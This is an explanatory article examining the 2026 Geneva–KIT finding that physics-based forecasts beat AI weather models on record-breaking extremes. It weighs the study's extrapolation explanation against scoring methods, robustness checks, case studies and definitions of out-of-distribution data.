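# Why AI weather models miss record-breaking extremes: the extrapolation explanation of the 2026 Geneva–KIT study

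## How weather forecasts are made, and the explanation to be tested

For decades, weather services have made their forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric physics. AI weather models are neural networks that instead forecast the weather from patterns in past weather. Since 2022, the best AI models have matched or beaten the leading physics-based systems on the usual measures of accuracy. They produce a ten-day forecast in a minute or less on a single chip, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer. Some large forecasting centres now run both kinds.

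Average scores show little about how well AI models forecast weather more extreme than anything in the historical record, because such events are too rare to affect the average much. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a leading physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than three well-known AI models did, although the AI models mostly had smaller errors across all weather. The researchers, chiefly from the University of Geneva and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, proposed that this happens because neural networks learn from examples and do not generalize reliably beyond the range of those examples. A record is by definition outside that range, and a warming climate keeps setting records.

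If they are right, the problem should affect any network trained on the same archive of past weather, not just the three models in the study. Newer evidence makes that doubtful. *Beyond the record* (October 2026) reports that AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes outperform leading physics-based systems on most of the variables and lead times it examined, including for events that exceed local records. Weighing the explanation against such evidence requires knowing how each kind of forecast is made and how meteorologists score it.

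### Physics-based forecasts

A forecast starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity throughout the atmosphere at one moment. Observations alone cannot provide this, because weather stations, satellites, aircraft and balloons leave gaps and their measurements contain errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental body whose forecasts are the field's usual benchmark, therefore combines the latest observations with a short forecast that began from the previous estimate. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on past-weather data calls the result an analysis.

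A computer model starts from the analysis and works forward in time. It divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and applies equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a moving fluid. The model uses these equations to calculate how fast each value in a grid cell is changing, based on the current values in that cell and the cells around it. It then advances every value by a short time step, recalculates the rates from the new values, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast time.

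Cloud formation and convection, the rising of warm air that builds thunderstorms, occur at scales smaller than a grid cell. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes how modellers represent such processes with approximate functions, a practice called parameterization. A physics-based model therefore combines well-established laws with approximations that its developers chose, and these approximations introduce errors.

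The physics-based model in the Geneva–KIT study is HRES, short for "high resolution", the most detailed global forecast up to ten days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF lists its grid spacing at about 9 kilometres, with 137 levels from the ground upwards. The forecast no longer exists under the name HRES. On 12 May 2026, about two weeks after the study appeared, ECMWF (2026) announced that it had removed the duplication between HRES and the main member of its set of parallel forecasts, which had become identical. The same upgrade ended ECMWF's real-time runs of AI models built elsewhere and introduced version 2 of its own AI system.

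### How an AI model learns to forecast

AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a global record of past weather without gaps. Meteorologists make one by repeating the blending procedure for each past moment across decades of old observations, using the same modern model throughout. The record is somewhat less certain in regions and periods where observations are sparse. Because a physical model fills the gaps, a network trained on a reanalysis learns partly from that model's physics.

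The European Centre's ERA5 reanalysis gives hourly values from 1940 onward on a grid of roughly 30 kilometres. Most current AI weather models were trained on it, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). ERA5's successor, ERA6, is due in 2027.

GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, takes in the current state of the global weather and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). Each state has 227 values at each of just over a million grid points, about 236 million numbers in all. The model computes a change to add to the current state instead of producing the new state from scratch.

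During training, the network receives states from the ERA5 archive for 1979–2017, and its output is compared with the ERA5 state that followed. Its 36.7 million internal parameters are then adjusted to reduce the average squared difference. At first the comparison covers a single six-hour step. Later in training, it covers forecasts of up to twelve consecutive steps, or three days. The network is given no laws of motion, and it picks up regularities only because they reduce the error on those 39 years of data.

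GraphCast forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next input, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. In *FuXi*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) liken this procedure to the time-stepping of physics-based models, but stress that a purely data-driven model lacks physical constraints, so errors can build up from step to step until the forecast no longer resembles real weather. AI developers have put much of their effort into this problem, and the other two AI models in the Geneva–KIT study were designed partly to address it.

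Pangu-Weather, from Huawei Cloud, consists of four separate networks, one each for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A week's forecast can therefore take seven 24-hour steps instead of 168 hourly ones. FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses six-hour steps and runs three networks in sequence, tuned for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15.

All three did well on the tests their developers set. GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Lead time is the time between a forecast's starting conditions and the moment it predicts. For example, a forecast for midnight on 3 January that starts from conditions at midnight on 1 January has a lead time of two days (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

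### One forecast or many, and how to score them

HRES and the three AI models, in the versions the study tested, are deterministic, meaning they issue one value for each place and time, with no measure of its uncertainty. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a slight change in the starting state can lead to quite different weather a week later, and the true starting state is never exactly known. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of many forecasts from slightly different starting states. The European Centre runs 51, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the method. One starts from the best available estimate, and the other 50 use slight perturbations to both the starting state and the model.

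If 35 of 50 forecasts put tomorrow's temperature above 30 °C, the ensemble gives that outcome a probability of about 70 per cent. Such forecasts are reliable if events given a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. AI models can also produce ensembles, and *Beyond the record* examined models that do.

Deterministic forecasts are easier to score. Take the error at each place and time as the forecast minus the observed value. Bias is the plain average of the errors. Root mean square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses weigh heavily and a miss in one direction cannot cancel a miss in the other. Suppose that two models each forecast the temperature on three hot days:

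| Observed (°C) | Forecast A (°C) | Error of A | Forecast B (°C) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 37 | −1 | 39 | +1 |
| 40 | 38 | −2 | 37 | −3 |
| 42 | 39 | −3 | 44 | +2 |

The squared errors add up to 14 for both models, so both have an RMSE of √(14/3), or about 2.2 °C. Model A is too cool every time, by more on the hotter days, and has a bias of −2 °C. Model B's errors fall in both directions and cancel out, so its bias is zero.

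The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which measures their scatter around their own average. For model A that is 4 + 0.67, so bias makes up most of the error. For model B it is 0 + 4.67, so the error is all scatter. The Geneva–KIT explanation concerns errors that tend to go in one direction, which show up as bias. A model can also forecast records badly through scatter alone, but that would not suggest a ceiling.

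For cold records, the sign of the bias is reversed, because a forecast that underestimates the cold is too warm and so has a positive bias. Zhang and colleagues also weight each grid cell by its area, since cells on a latitude–longitude grid get smaller towards the poles.

Scoring also requires choosing a dataset to treat as the truth. Researchers usually score AI models against ERA5, the data the models learned from, and HRES against HRES-fc0, a dataset made up of the starting states of successive HRES forecasts. Lam and colleagues explain that HRES does not start from ERA5, so scoring it against ERA5 would show an error even at the start of the forecast.

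### The explanation in five premises

Zhang and colleagues make their argument in the discussion section of the paper, and they restated it in press releases and interviews. Taken apart, it has five premises:

1. A record-breaking event lies outside the data from which the AI model learned.
2. Neural networks do not generalize reliably outside their training data.
3. The AI models' errors on records have the pattern that such a failure would leave.
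4. Physical equations have no bound at the edge of past observations.
5. A warming climate keeps producing records.

The authors conclude that the AI models forecast records less well than HRES because they learn from data instead of solving physical equations. They therefore advise warning services not to rely on AI models alone, and governments to keep funding physics-based forecasting alongside them.

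The paper defines a heat record as a temperature above every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017, and it defines cold and wind records in the same way. The AI models trained on those years, with small exceptions, so the paper treats records as lying outside the training data. It calls such events out-of-distribution, a machine-learning term for cases unlike the training data, and calls predicting them "extrapolation".

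Zhang and colleagues describe extrapolation beyond the training data as a well-known difficulty for neural networks, citing work on image classification, on predicting how well altered proteins function, and on large language models. They say the AI weather models "essentially interpolate" between the weather patterns of 1979–2017. In conference slides from May 2026, they illustrated the point with a toy problem from the statistical literature, in which several networks learn a curve from data between −2 and 2. The networks all fit almost perfectly within that interval, but the researchers call their behaviour outside it "uncontrollable and arbitrary".

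Sebastian Engelke, a statistician at Geneva and the paper's senior author, put this more simply in Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026): neural networks struggle to predict beyond previously observed values. He described the AI models to Tandon as "relatively constrained to the range" of their training data.

The pattern of the errors links this general weakness to the weather models. The AI forecasts were too cool on heat records and too warm on cold records, and the bias grew almost linearly with the record margin, the amount by which an event exceeded the old record. A ceiling on the forecasts would produce this pattern. If a model could never forecast more than the old record of 38 °C, it would be at least 1 °C too low when the temperature reached 39 °C and at least 3 °C too low at 41 °C, with the minimum error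 growing by one degree for each further degree of heat. The paper describes an "implicit (soft) cap", soft because the AI models did forecast some records, though too few of them and too weak.

Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that AI models tend to stay within the extremes already observed, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The paper adds a smaller piece of evidence of the same kind, which is that the AI models tended to go wrong on the same events. The authors think shared biases from the models' common training data may be the reason.

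HRES, by contrast, works from equations that hold at any temperature the atmosphere can reach. *Beyond the record*, whose findings go against the study's wider claim, likewise describes the equations as having "no special boundary at a historical record". Zhang, a co-author of the study, said in the Geneva release that physics-based models "can theoretically represent" unprecedented situations. In the Karlsruhe release, co-author Engelke went further and said that their basis in physical law ensures that the forecasts stay reliable when the atmosphere enters states not yet observed. But an approximation for clouds could allow a model to represent such a state without making its forecast reliable.

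The other four premises are enough to explain why an AI model misses a record, and the premise about warming shows why the misses matter. In a stable climate, records become rarer as the archive lengthens, so a model that missed them would fail less and less often. In a warming climate, heat records keep being broken, sometimes by wide margins. Tandon mentions the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and Canada, which broke local records by up to 5 °C. A model trained on data from 1979–2017 and never retrained would have to forecast conditions outside its training data more often each decade, and people most need warnings in those conditions.

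The 2026 Geneva–KIT study hedges its explanation, though not equally throughout. It says that the difference between data-driven and physics-based modelling "likely explains" the gap in performance. It also says that the growth of the bias with the record margin "strongly suggests" a systematic extrapolation problem, and that the AI models' errors are "at least partly due" to one, which leaves room for other causes. Elsewhere it reports "strong evidence" of a "structural extrapolation problem", and the press releases drop most of the qualifications. The hedging is appropriate because the researchers inferred the cause from errors in publicly archived forecasts and did not test it by retraining a network with more or fewer extremes in its data.

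The August 2025 preprint *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) already gave the same explanation in nearly the same words. Erich Fischer, the climate scientist among its authors, told Tandon that the result was "not unexpected".

One passage, on AI ensembles, changed between the two versions. The study did not test these systems, but both versions state that they "likely face similar extrapolation challenges". The preprint presented this as something the results suggested, while the published paper bases it on the fact that AI ensembles learn from the same ERA5 data as the deterministic models. That turns the explanation into a prediction about systems outside the study. Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the Geneva and Karlsruhe researchers were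 testing this prediction themselves by June 2026.

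## What the Geneva–KIT study tested and found

Most earlier evidence on how AI models forecast unprecedented weather came from single events, and it was mixed. Zhang and colleagues reviewed it in their May 2026 conference slides. AI models forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones better than HRES did, but made larger errors in the storms' intensity than physics-based forecasts. In 2021, AI models did well on a North American winter storm but worse than HRES on a heatwave a few months later. Such cases are hard to generalize from because each event has its own causes and a model may get one right by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected the records set on land over a whole year and scored the models on all of them together.

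### Which events counted as records

Each grid cell and calendar month has its own old record. If x(s, t) is the ERA5 temperature two metres above the ground in cell s at time t, the old record for month m is

r(s, m) = the maximum of x(s, t) over all times t in month m, 1979–2017,

and a temperature in the test year is a heat record if x(s, t) > r(s, m). Cold records use the minimum instead, and wind records use the highest wind speed ten metres above the ground. The old record stays fixed. Even if July 2018 was hotter than any July before it, a July day in 2020 only has to beat the values up to 2017, because nobody retrained the AI models in between.

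A heat record in this sense can occur in cold weather. A January day in Siberia counts if it is warmer than every January value in the baseline. The Siberian heatwave of early 2020 is among the best-known events in the set.

For 2020, the main test year, Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records across 244,450 land cells. They scored each day at midnight and noon Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which gave about 179 million combinations of cell and time. Roughly one in 1,100 of these was a heat record. There were far fewer separate weather events than records, because one hot spell can break the record in thousands of neighbouring cells and again the next day.

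Scoring only two times a day also affects where the records fall. The old record is the most extreme value at 00, 06, 12 or 18 UTC, but the main test uses only the values at 00 and 12 UTC. Where the afternoon peak comes near 06 or 18 UTC, temperatures at the scored times can rarely beat the old record. This probably explains why South America, South-East Asia and Australia have few or no records in the main set. More appeared there when the researchers also scored the other two times.

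The forecasts came from WeatherBench 2, a public archive for comparing weather models. It held GraphCast forecasts only for 2018 and 2020 and FuXi forecasts only for 2020, which determined the choice of years. The researchers excluded the oceans and the area south of 60°S, where some AI models behaved erratically. The GraphCast version used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, two years beyond the baseline, so an event that broke the baseline record may not have been unprecedented in the model's training data.

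### Errors on all weather and on records

Across all land weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, though Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time up to ten days.

The paper plots these errors as curves without listing the values, so the sizes given here are estimates from the chart scales. For all weather, the temperature errors run from roughly 1 °C at the shortest lead times to about 4 °C at ten days. For records, the largest errors are about 8 °C for heat and 10 °C for cold. The largest wind error is just under 2 metres per second for all weather and about 7 metres per second for records.

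HRES's advantage over the AI models was greatest at short lead times, where forecasting is easiest, and shrank beyond five days. Errors on records still grew with lead time. The gap at short lead times is informative because chaos has had little time to pull the forecast away from the real weather, so more of the error comes from the model itself.

Differences in the data used for scoring also matter most at short lead times, when forecast errors are still small. As is customary, the researchers scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. At the places and times of the ERA5 records, HRES-fc0 seems to have been slightly less extreme for heat and cold, which gave HRES a slightly easier target. The starting data favored the AI models, because the ERA5 states they began from include observations made up to nine hours after the nominal start, compared with three hours for HRES.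 The researchers argue that their result is stronger because HRES won despite this disadvantage.

### Forecasts that fall further short as the margin grows

The study also computed the bias to see whether forecasts of records were too weak or too strong. Across all weather, the temperature biases were small, within about 0.3 °C in the charts of the 2025 preprint by Zhang and colleagues. They also differed in direction: GraphCast ran slightly cool, and FuXi ran warm at lead times beyond seven days. For record heat, cold and wind, all three AI models made forecasts that were too close to ordinary weather. FuXi's overall warm bias at long lead times makes it hard to attribute this pattern to a general cold bias.

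A map of GraphCast's two-day forecasts shows that the model underpredicted heat records across the tropics, the middle latitudes and the far north. HRES's errors were more evenly split between overprediction and underprediction. Because the physical causes of record heat differ a good deal between these regions, the researchers look for a common cause in the model.

The researchers then averaged the forecast errors over all events that beat the old record by at least a given margin, up to about 6 °C for temperature and 6 metres per second for wind. The AI models' bias grew almost linearly with this margin and accounted for most of their error. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records slightly, though much less than the AI models did. The preprint had described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat as well, so the published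 version draws a slightly weaker contrast.

The scales of these charts also allow a rough check of whether the old record acts as a ceiling on AI forecasts. If it did, the forecasts would be too low by at least the margin by which the record was broken. For heat records broken by at least 6 °C, the largest bias at a two-day lead time is about 5 °C, so the AI forecasts of those events must have averaged somewhat above the old record, though still well below the observed temperatures.

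For cold and wind, the largest biases are about 10 °C and 12 metres per second, well above the 6-unit margin that defines the group. Unless the records in that group were broken by much more than 6 units, the worst forecasts did not reach the old record. The heat result is consistent with the study's phrase "implicit (soft) cap", but a cap at the old record, soft or hard, would not by itself explain forecasts that stop well short of it.

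Part of this pattern may also come from selecting events by their outcome. Among events chosen because they turned out extreme, cautious forecasts will look too weak, even if the forecaster had good reason for caution. This effect grows with how extreme the events are.

### How often the models forecast a record

The AI models also forecast too few records. HRES forecast about as many as occurred in HRES-fc0, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. Pangu-Weather's count zigzags as lead time increases, because the model reaches some lead times with its 24-hour network alone and others by adding steps of its 6-hour network. Both networks were trained on the same archive, so the difference between them must come from something other than the range of the training data, such as step length.

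A model could forecast the right number of records but in the wrong places or on the wrong days. To test for this, the study measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Suppose 100 records occur and a model forecasts 60, of which 45 are correct. Its precision is 45/60, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 45/100, or 45 per cent. Forecasting more records usually raises a model's recall but lowers its precision.

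To compare models across this trade-off, the researchers shifted all of a model's forecasts by −1.5 to +1.5 of their standard deviations for each place and month, and recomputed precision and recall after each shift. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for all three kinds of record. It also did better than Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast did better than HRES on the same kind of test for more moderate extremes.

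If GraphCast's only fault were forecasting every extreme somewhat too weakly, raising its forecasts should have brought it close to HRES. It still trailed HRES, so it was probably also worse at predicting which situations would end in a record. A ceiling on its forecasts would not obviously cause that second weakness alone.

The final test turns each forecast and each outcome into a 1 if it exceeds the old record and a 0 if it does not, and then correlates them. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives these values for two-day forecasts in 2020:

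| Pair | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES and HRES-fc0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast and ERA5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather and ERA5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| FuXi and ERA5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GraphCast and Pangu-Weather | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GraphCast and FuXi | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pangu-Weather and FuXi | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

HRES matched its reference better than any AI model matched ERA5, by a modest margin for heat and a large one for wind. This pattern doesn't quite fit an explanation based on a warming climate, in which heat exceeds its old range more often than other variables do.

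The AI models' forecasts matched one another more closely than they matched the outcome. Some agreement is expected because all the models get some records right. If their errors were unrelated, the correlation between two models would equal the product of their correlations with the truth. For GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on heat, that product is 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.25. The actual correlation is 0.61, so the models clearly tend to go wrong on the same events.

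The Geneva–KIT study suggests that shared training data may explain the AI models' shared errors, but GraphCast also shares errors with HRES, which has no training data. In a separate comparison in the preprint, the version of GraphCast adapted for operational use had a correlation of 0.56 with HRES on cold records, while unrelated errors would give about 0.37. Any two good forecasts will tend to miss the same surprises because their starting estimates of the atmosphere leave the same things uncertain. The AI models resemble each other more closely than GraphCast resembles HRES, so their shared training data may still play a part.

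### Checks on the result

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways to see whether the ranking depended on their choices. Two of these checks change the definition of a record, and the table compares their 2020 counts with those of the main test:

| Definition of a record, 2020 | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5, calendar month (main test) | 162,751 | 32,991 | 53,345 |
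| ERA5, 31-day running window | 90,471 | 18,054 | not reported |
| HRES-fc0, calendar month | 170,136 | 109,155 | 338,235 |

In the northern spring, calendar-month heat records favour late April over early April because the season is further along. To address this, the researchers used a running window that compared each day with the 15 days before and after it in every baseline year, so late April also had to beat early May. This cut the number of heat records by almost half. About 70 per cent of the remaining events were also records by the monthly definition, and HRES still forecast them better than the AI models did.

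In the HRES-fc0 check, the researchers scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same data, and HRES again outperformed them. They counted a record wherever HRES-fc0 exceeded the old ERA5 record. This produced six times as many wind records as the main test, possibly because HRES-fc0 has a finer grid and picks up stronger local winds. Many of these records may therefore reflect the change of dataset more than the weather.

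The operational GraphCast is an odd test of extrapolation, however, because its developers fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0 data for 2016–2021, which includes the test year. Its training data therefore contained the 2020 records, though only as a tiny fraction, and it still did worse than HRES. This result supports the ranking of the models, but a lack of exposure to such values cannot fully explain the deficit.

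Other checks kept the original definition. The ranking held in 2018, when the tropical Pacific was moving from La Niña to El Niño, the reverse of its shift in 2020. These are the cool and warm phases of a natural cycle that strongly affects where temperature records occur. The 2018 test covers only GraphCast and Pangu-Weather because FuXi forecasts were not available. The ranking also held across seasons and climate zones, at 06 and 18 UTC, and when the researchers kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month to avoid counting a long hot spell many times at one place.

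Scoring only events that turned out extreme rewards models that exaggerate, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, the study also compared HRES and the operational GraphCast on cases in which both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate, which makes it less likely that its advantage came only from predicting extremes too often. However, this test covers far fewer events and leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, so it cannot show why GraphCast missed those.

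Together, the checks make it hard to dismiss the ranking as an accident of one year or one definition. They give less support to the extrapolation explanation, because each check changes the events or the reference data but uses the same few models, which have much the same training.

### What the study left out

The study excludes rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases and depend strongly on resolution. Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University, who commented on the study for Tandon, called extreme rainfall an important area for future research and said it is hard to model and to observe.

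The study also did not compare the forecasts with measurements from weather stations. Both reference datasets were produced with physics-based models from the European Centre, and a grid-cell average can differ from what a thermometer records. Zhang and colleagues suggest station data as a useful next test.

The researchers also acknowledge that one event may be counted many times across neighbouring cells. Keeping only the largest exceedance per month removes repetition in time but not in space. The 95 per cent confidence bands on the charts are therefore probably too narrow, because both the bands and the bootstrap used to check them appear to treat the records as independent. A few large heatwaves could account for much of the 2020 result, although the agreement between regions and years makes this less likely.

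The authors tested the three AI models on only two years, but they expect the result to hold for these models in more recent years, because AI models tend to do worse the further a test year is from their training period. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who has published on AI forecasts of extremes and was not involved in the study, told Tandon that the three models belong to an "older generation" and that the developers of newer probabilistic models claim to capture extremes better. Co-author Sebastian Engelke agreed that it was important to evaluate the newer models. Zhang told Dumé that some of the most recent models come from large technology companies and are not public, which makes them harder to evaluate.

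The other outside reactions in April 2026 were favourable. Olivetti said the results were a reason to be cautious about relying too heavily on AI models. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne found them "very interesting, but not too surprising" and thought they justified running physics-based models despite the enormous computing power required.

### How the result fits with other evidence

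*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest survey of the subject so far. Olivetti is a co-author. The reviewers searched a literature database on 30 October and found 646 distinct items. They excluded preprints and kept 73 peer-reviewed papers that compared AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes.

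The reviewers separate rare extremes within the range of the training data from records that exceed it. Within that range, AI models mostly forecast extreme temperatures and tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models do, with exceptions at high latitudes and at longer lead times over many land areas. For records, the reviewers conclude that physics-based models are still better.

Only a handful of the 73 papers that Messori and colleagues assessed deal explicitly with records, and they call the Geneva–KIT study the most comprehensive test available. Their conclusion on records therefore rests largely on that study, with support from work on individual events. They also mention contrasting results that have not yet passed peer review, but leave these out of the formal assessment.

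The extrapolation explanation would predict this contrast between the two kinds of extreme. But the review also describes AI models underestimating events that it places within the training range. They often forecast tropical cyclones that are too weak, and they miss the strongest winds in some storms. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the track but underestimated near-surface winds, while the physics-based model did not. If AI models underestimate strong winds even within the range of past data, some of their error on record-breaking winds may have the same cause, whatever it is.

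The June 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and western Canada is the individual event that most closely matches the Geneva–KIT test. Temperatures reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's previous record, and more than 1,400 people died. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, another AI model trained on ERA5. Zhang, Zscheischler and Engelke worked on that paper and later on the Geneva–KIT study.

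In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, every model made large errors, which reached at least twice HRES's usual ten-day error, and four times that level in Portland. FourCastNet did worst, and no model was clearly best. HRES did worse than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in the first days of July, when the heat broke.

When the researchers averaged the errors over the whole affected region for the three hottest days, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at lead times of up to six and a half days, whereas the AI models had smaller errors in the ordinary early summer of 2022. This reversal in ranking resembles the Geneva–KIT result. At lead times beyond a week, the AI models' errors reached three or more times their 2022 size, and those of HRES reached twice theirs. Pasche and colleagues suggested that extrapolation might be the reason, but warned that the sample was small.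 HRES has no training range to exceed, so its inaccurate forecasts show that the event was also hard to predict for reasons unrelated to extrapolation.

For the North American winter storm of February 2021, however, the same researchers found that the AI models forecast wind chill, which combines cold and wind, substantially better than HRES did. In the humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023, the AI models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh. That comparison is hard to interpret because none of the AI models forecasts humidity at the surface, so the researchers had to use a substitute.

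Messori and colleagues review two further cases in which AI models predicted the timing and place of an event better than its strength. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in twelve hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted when and where the front would arrive better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce its sharpness. When record rain fell on the Chinese province of Henan in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES and, in forecasts begun a few days ahead, followed its course over time more closely. However, GraphCast underestimated the amount of rain and predicted it less accurately than HRES, even in forecasts begun as the rain started.

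In both cases the AI models forecast an unusual event at the right time and place but underestimated how extreme it would be. A network that failed completely outside its training range would be unlikely to get the time and place right. The cases fit a narrower version of the extrapolation explanation, in which the models predict the large-scale weather pattern well but underestimate the most extreme local values. They would also fit a model that smooths out sharp peaks, whether or not those peaks are records.

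Nearly all the evidence on records concerns deterministic models trained to minimize the average squared error. One exception in the review is GenEPS, an AI ensemble tested on the extreme heatwave of June 2023 in northern China. It gave better probability forecasts than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, although both ensemble averages were too cool in the north-east of the region. Messori and colleagues note that developers have often tested their own AI ensembles, and that independent evaluations are largely lacking.

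## What it means for weather to lie outside the training data

The extrapolation explanation assumes that a record-breaking event lies outside the AI model's training data. This is easy to check for a single number. If no July temperature at a place exceeded 38 °C in training data from 1979 to 2017, then 39 °C lies outside that data. But GraphCast starts from two global weather states of about 236 million numbers each, and there are several ways to define the boundary of the training data for so many numbers. Which days fall outside depends on the definition, even for the ordinary days on which AI models mostly beat HRES.

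### The range of each variable

A variable's training range runs from its lowest to its highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues count a point as out-of-distribution if at least one variable falls outside its training range. They illustrate this by plotting temperature against wind speed for August weather in one Californian grid cell. The two ranges form a rectangle, and the records of August 2020 are the points outside it.

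Out-of-distribution weather in this sense is rare for a single cell. On average, about 222 land cells, or 0.09 per cent, were breaking a heat record at any one of the 732 times the study scored in 2020. But GraphCast takes in the state of the whole globe, and almost every global state in 2020 must have included some values outside their training range. Cold and wind records raise the average to about 340 per scored time, and that covers only two surface variables over land, while GraphCast's state also includes the oceans and the air at many heights.

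Even a stable climate would produce many such values. If a land cell's highest January temperature is equally likely to occur in any of 39 past years or a new one, the new year has a 1 in 40 chance of setting the record. Around 6,000 land cells would then set a January heat record in a typical year.

AI models still forecast most of the weather of 2020 well, so an out-of-range value somewhere in the input cannot be enough to spoil a forecast. The definition is informative only for the cell that breaks the record and perhaps its surroundings.

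### The convex hull of all variables

A separate range for each variable does not show which combinations have occurred. Suppose that past Augusts in a cell included hot, calm days and cool, windy days, but never a hot, windy one. A hot, windy day could then be unlike anything in the archive without breaking the record for temperature or wind speed.

The convex hull takes such combinations into account. It is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points, which in two dimensions is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. A point z lies in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if

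z = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1,

in other words, if it is a weighted average of past cases. The hull always fits inside the rectangle of ranges. Every record is therefore outside the hull too, but many points outside the hull break no record. Zhang and colleagues call their own definition "stronger" for this reason. They chose it over the hull because hulls become too expensive to compute with many variables.

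A more basic drawback is that new data with more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the hull, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start with Bárány and Füredi's theorem about N random points inside a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a further random point almost surely falls inside the hull if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. At six-hour intervals, the years 1979–2017 supply about 57,000 global states, each with 236 million dimensions.

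*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that when there are more dimensions than points, the hull is flat, like a triangle in three-dimensional space, so a new point almost never lies exactly in it. This happens even if the world has not changed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point for new data from the same distribution as the old.

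The atmosphere can vary in far fewer than 236 million independent ways, because neighbouring cells have similar temperatures and physics ties pressure to wind. That does not guarantee that new weather will fall inside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data that lay along a single curve. One number was enough to locate a point on the curve, but new points still fell outside the hull because the curve bent through many dimensions.

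They found much the same with real images, even after a trained image network had reduced each one to 512 summary values. When they kept 10 of those values, at least 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull. When they kept 30, the share dropped to about 14 per cent for handwritten digits and at most 1 per cent for photographs.

If "outside the training data" means outside the hull, practically every ordinary day of 2020 was outside the training data, as were the records. Being outside the hull therefore does not distinguish the weather on which AI models beat HRES from the weather on which they lost to it. The claim that neural networks are unreliable outside the hull is also wrong as a general rule. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a network generalizes.

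Zhang and colleagues cite that paper in their methods section, yet they write in their discussion that AI models "essentially interpolate" between past weather patterns. The models hardly ever interpolate in the convex-hull sense, so the phrase makes more sense if it means that most new weather resembles past weather closely enough for the learned relationships to hold.

### How densely the data cover a region

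That reading leads to a third definition, in which a state is out-of-distribution if the training data contain few or no states like it. Formally, the probability density of the training data at that state is below some cutoff. In practice, researchers often measure the distance to the nearest training examples instead. The study's methods section gives a similar general description of extrapolation, in which an input is "far away from the distribution" of the training inputs.

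Some evidence suggests that a case's distance from the training data matters more than whether it lies inside the hull. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) examined classification networks and found no obvious link between their accuracy and the share of test cases inside the hull. Correctly classified cases were closer to the training set than misclassified ones, both inside and outside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images all fall outside the training hull, and describes the extent of this extrapolation as significant but limited. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) also suggests that the hull may be too strict and describes an enlarged version.

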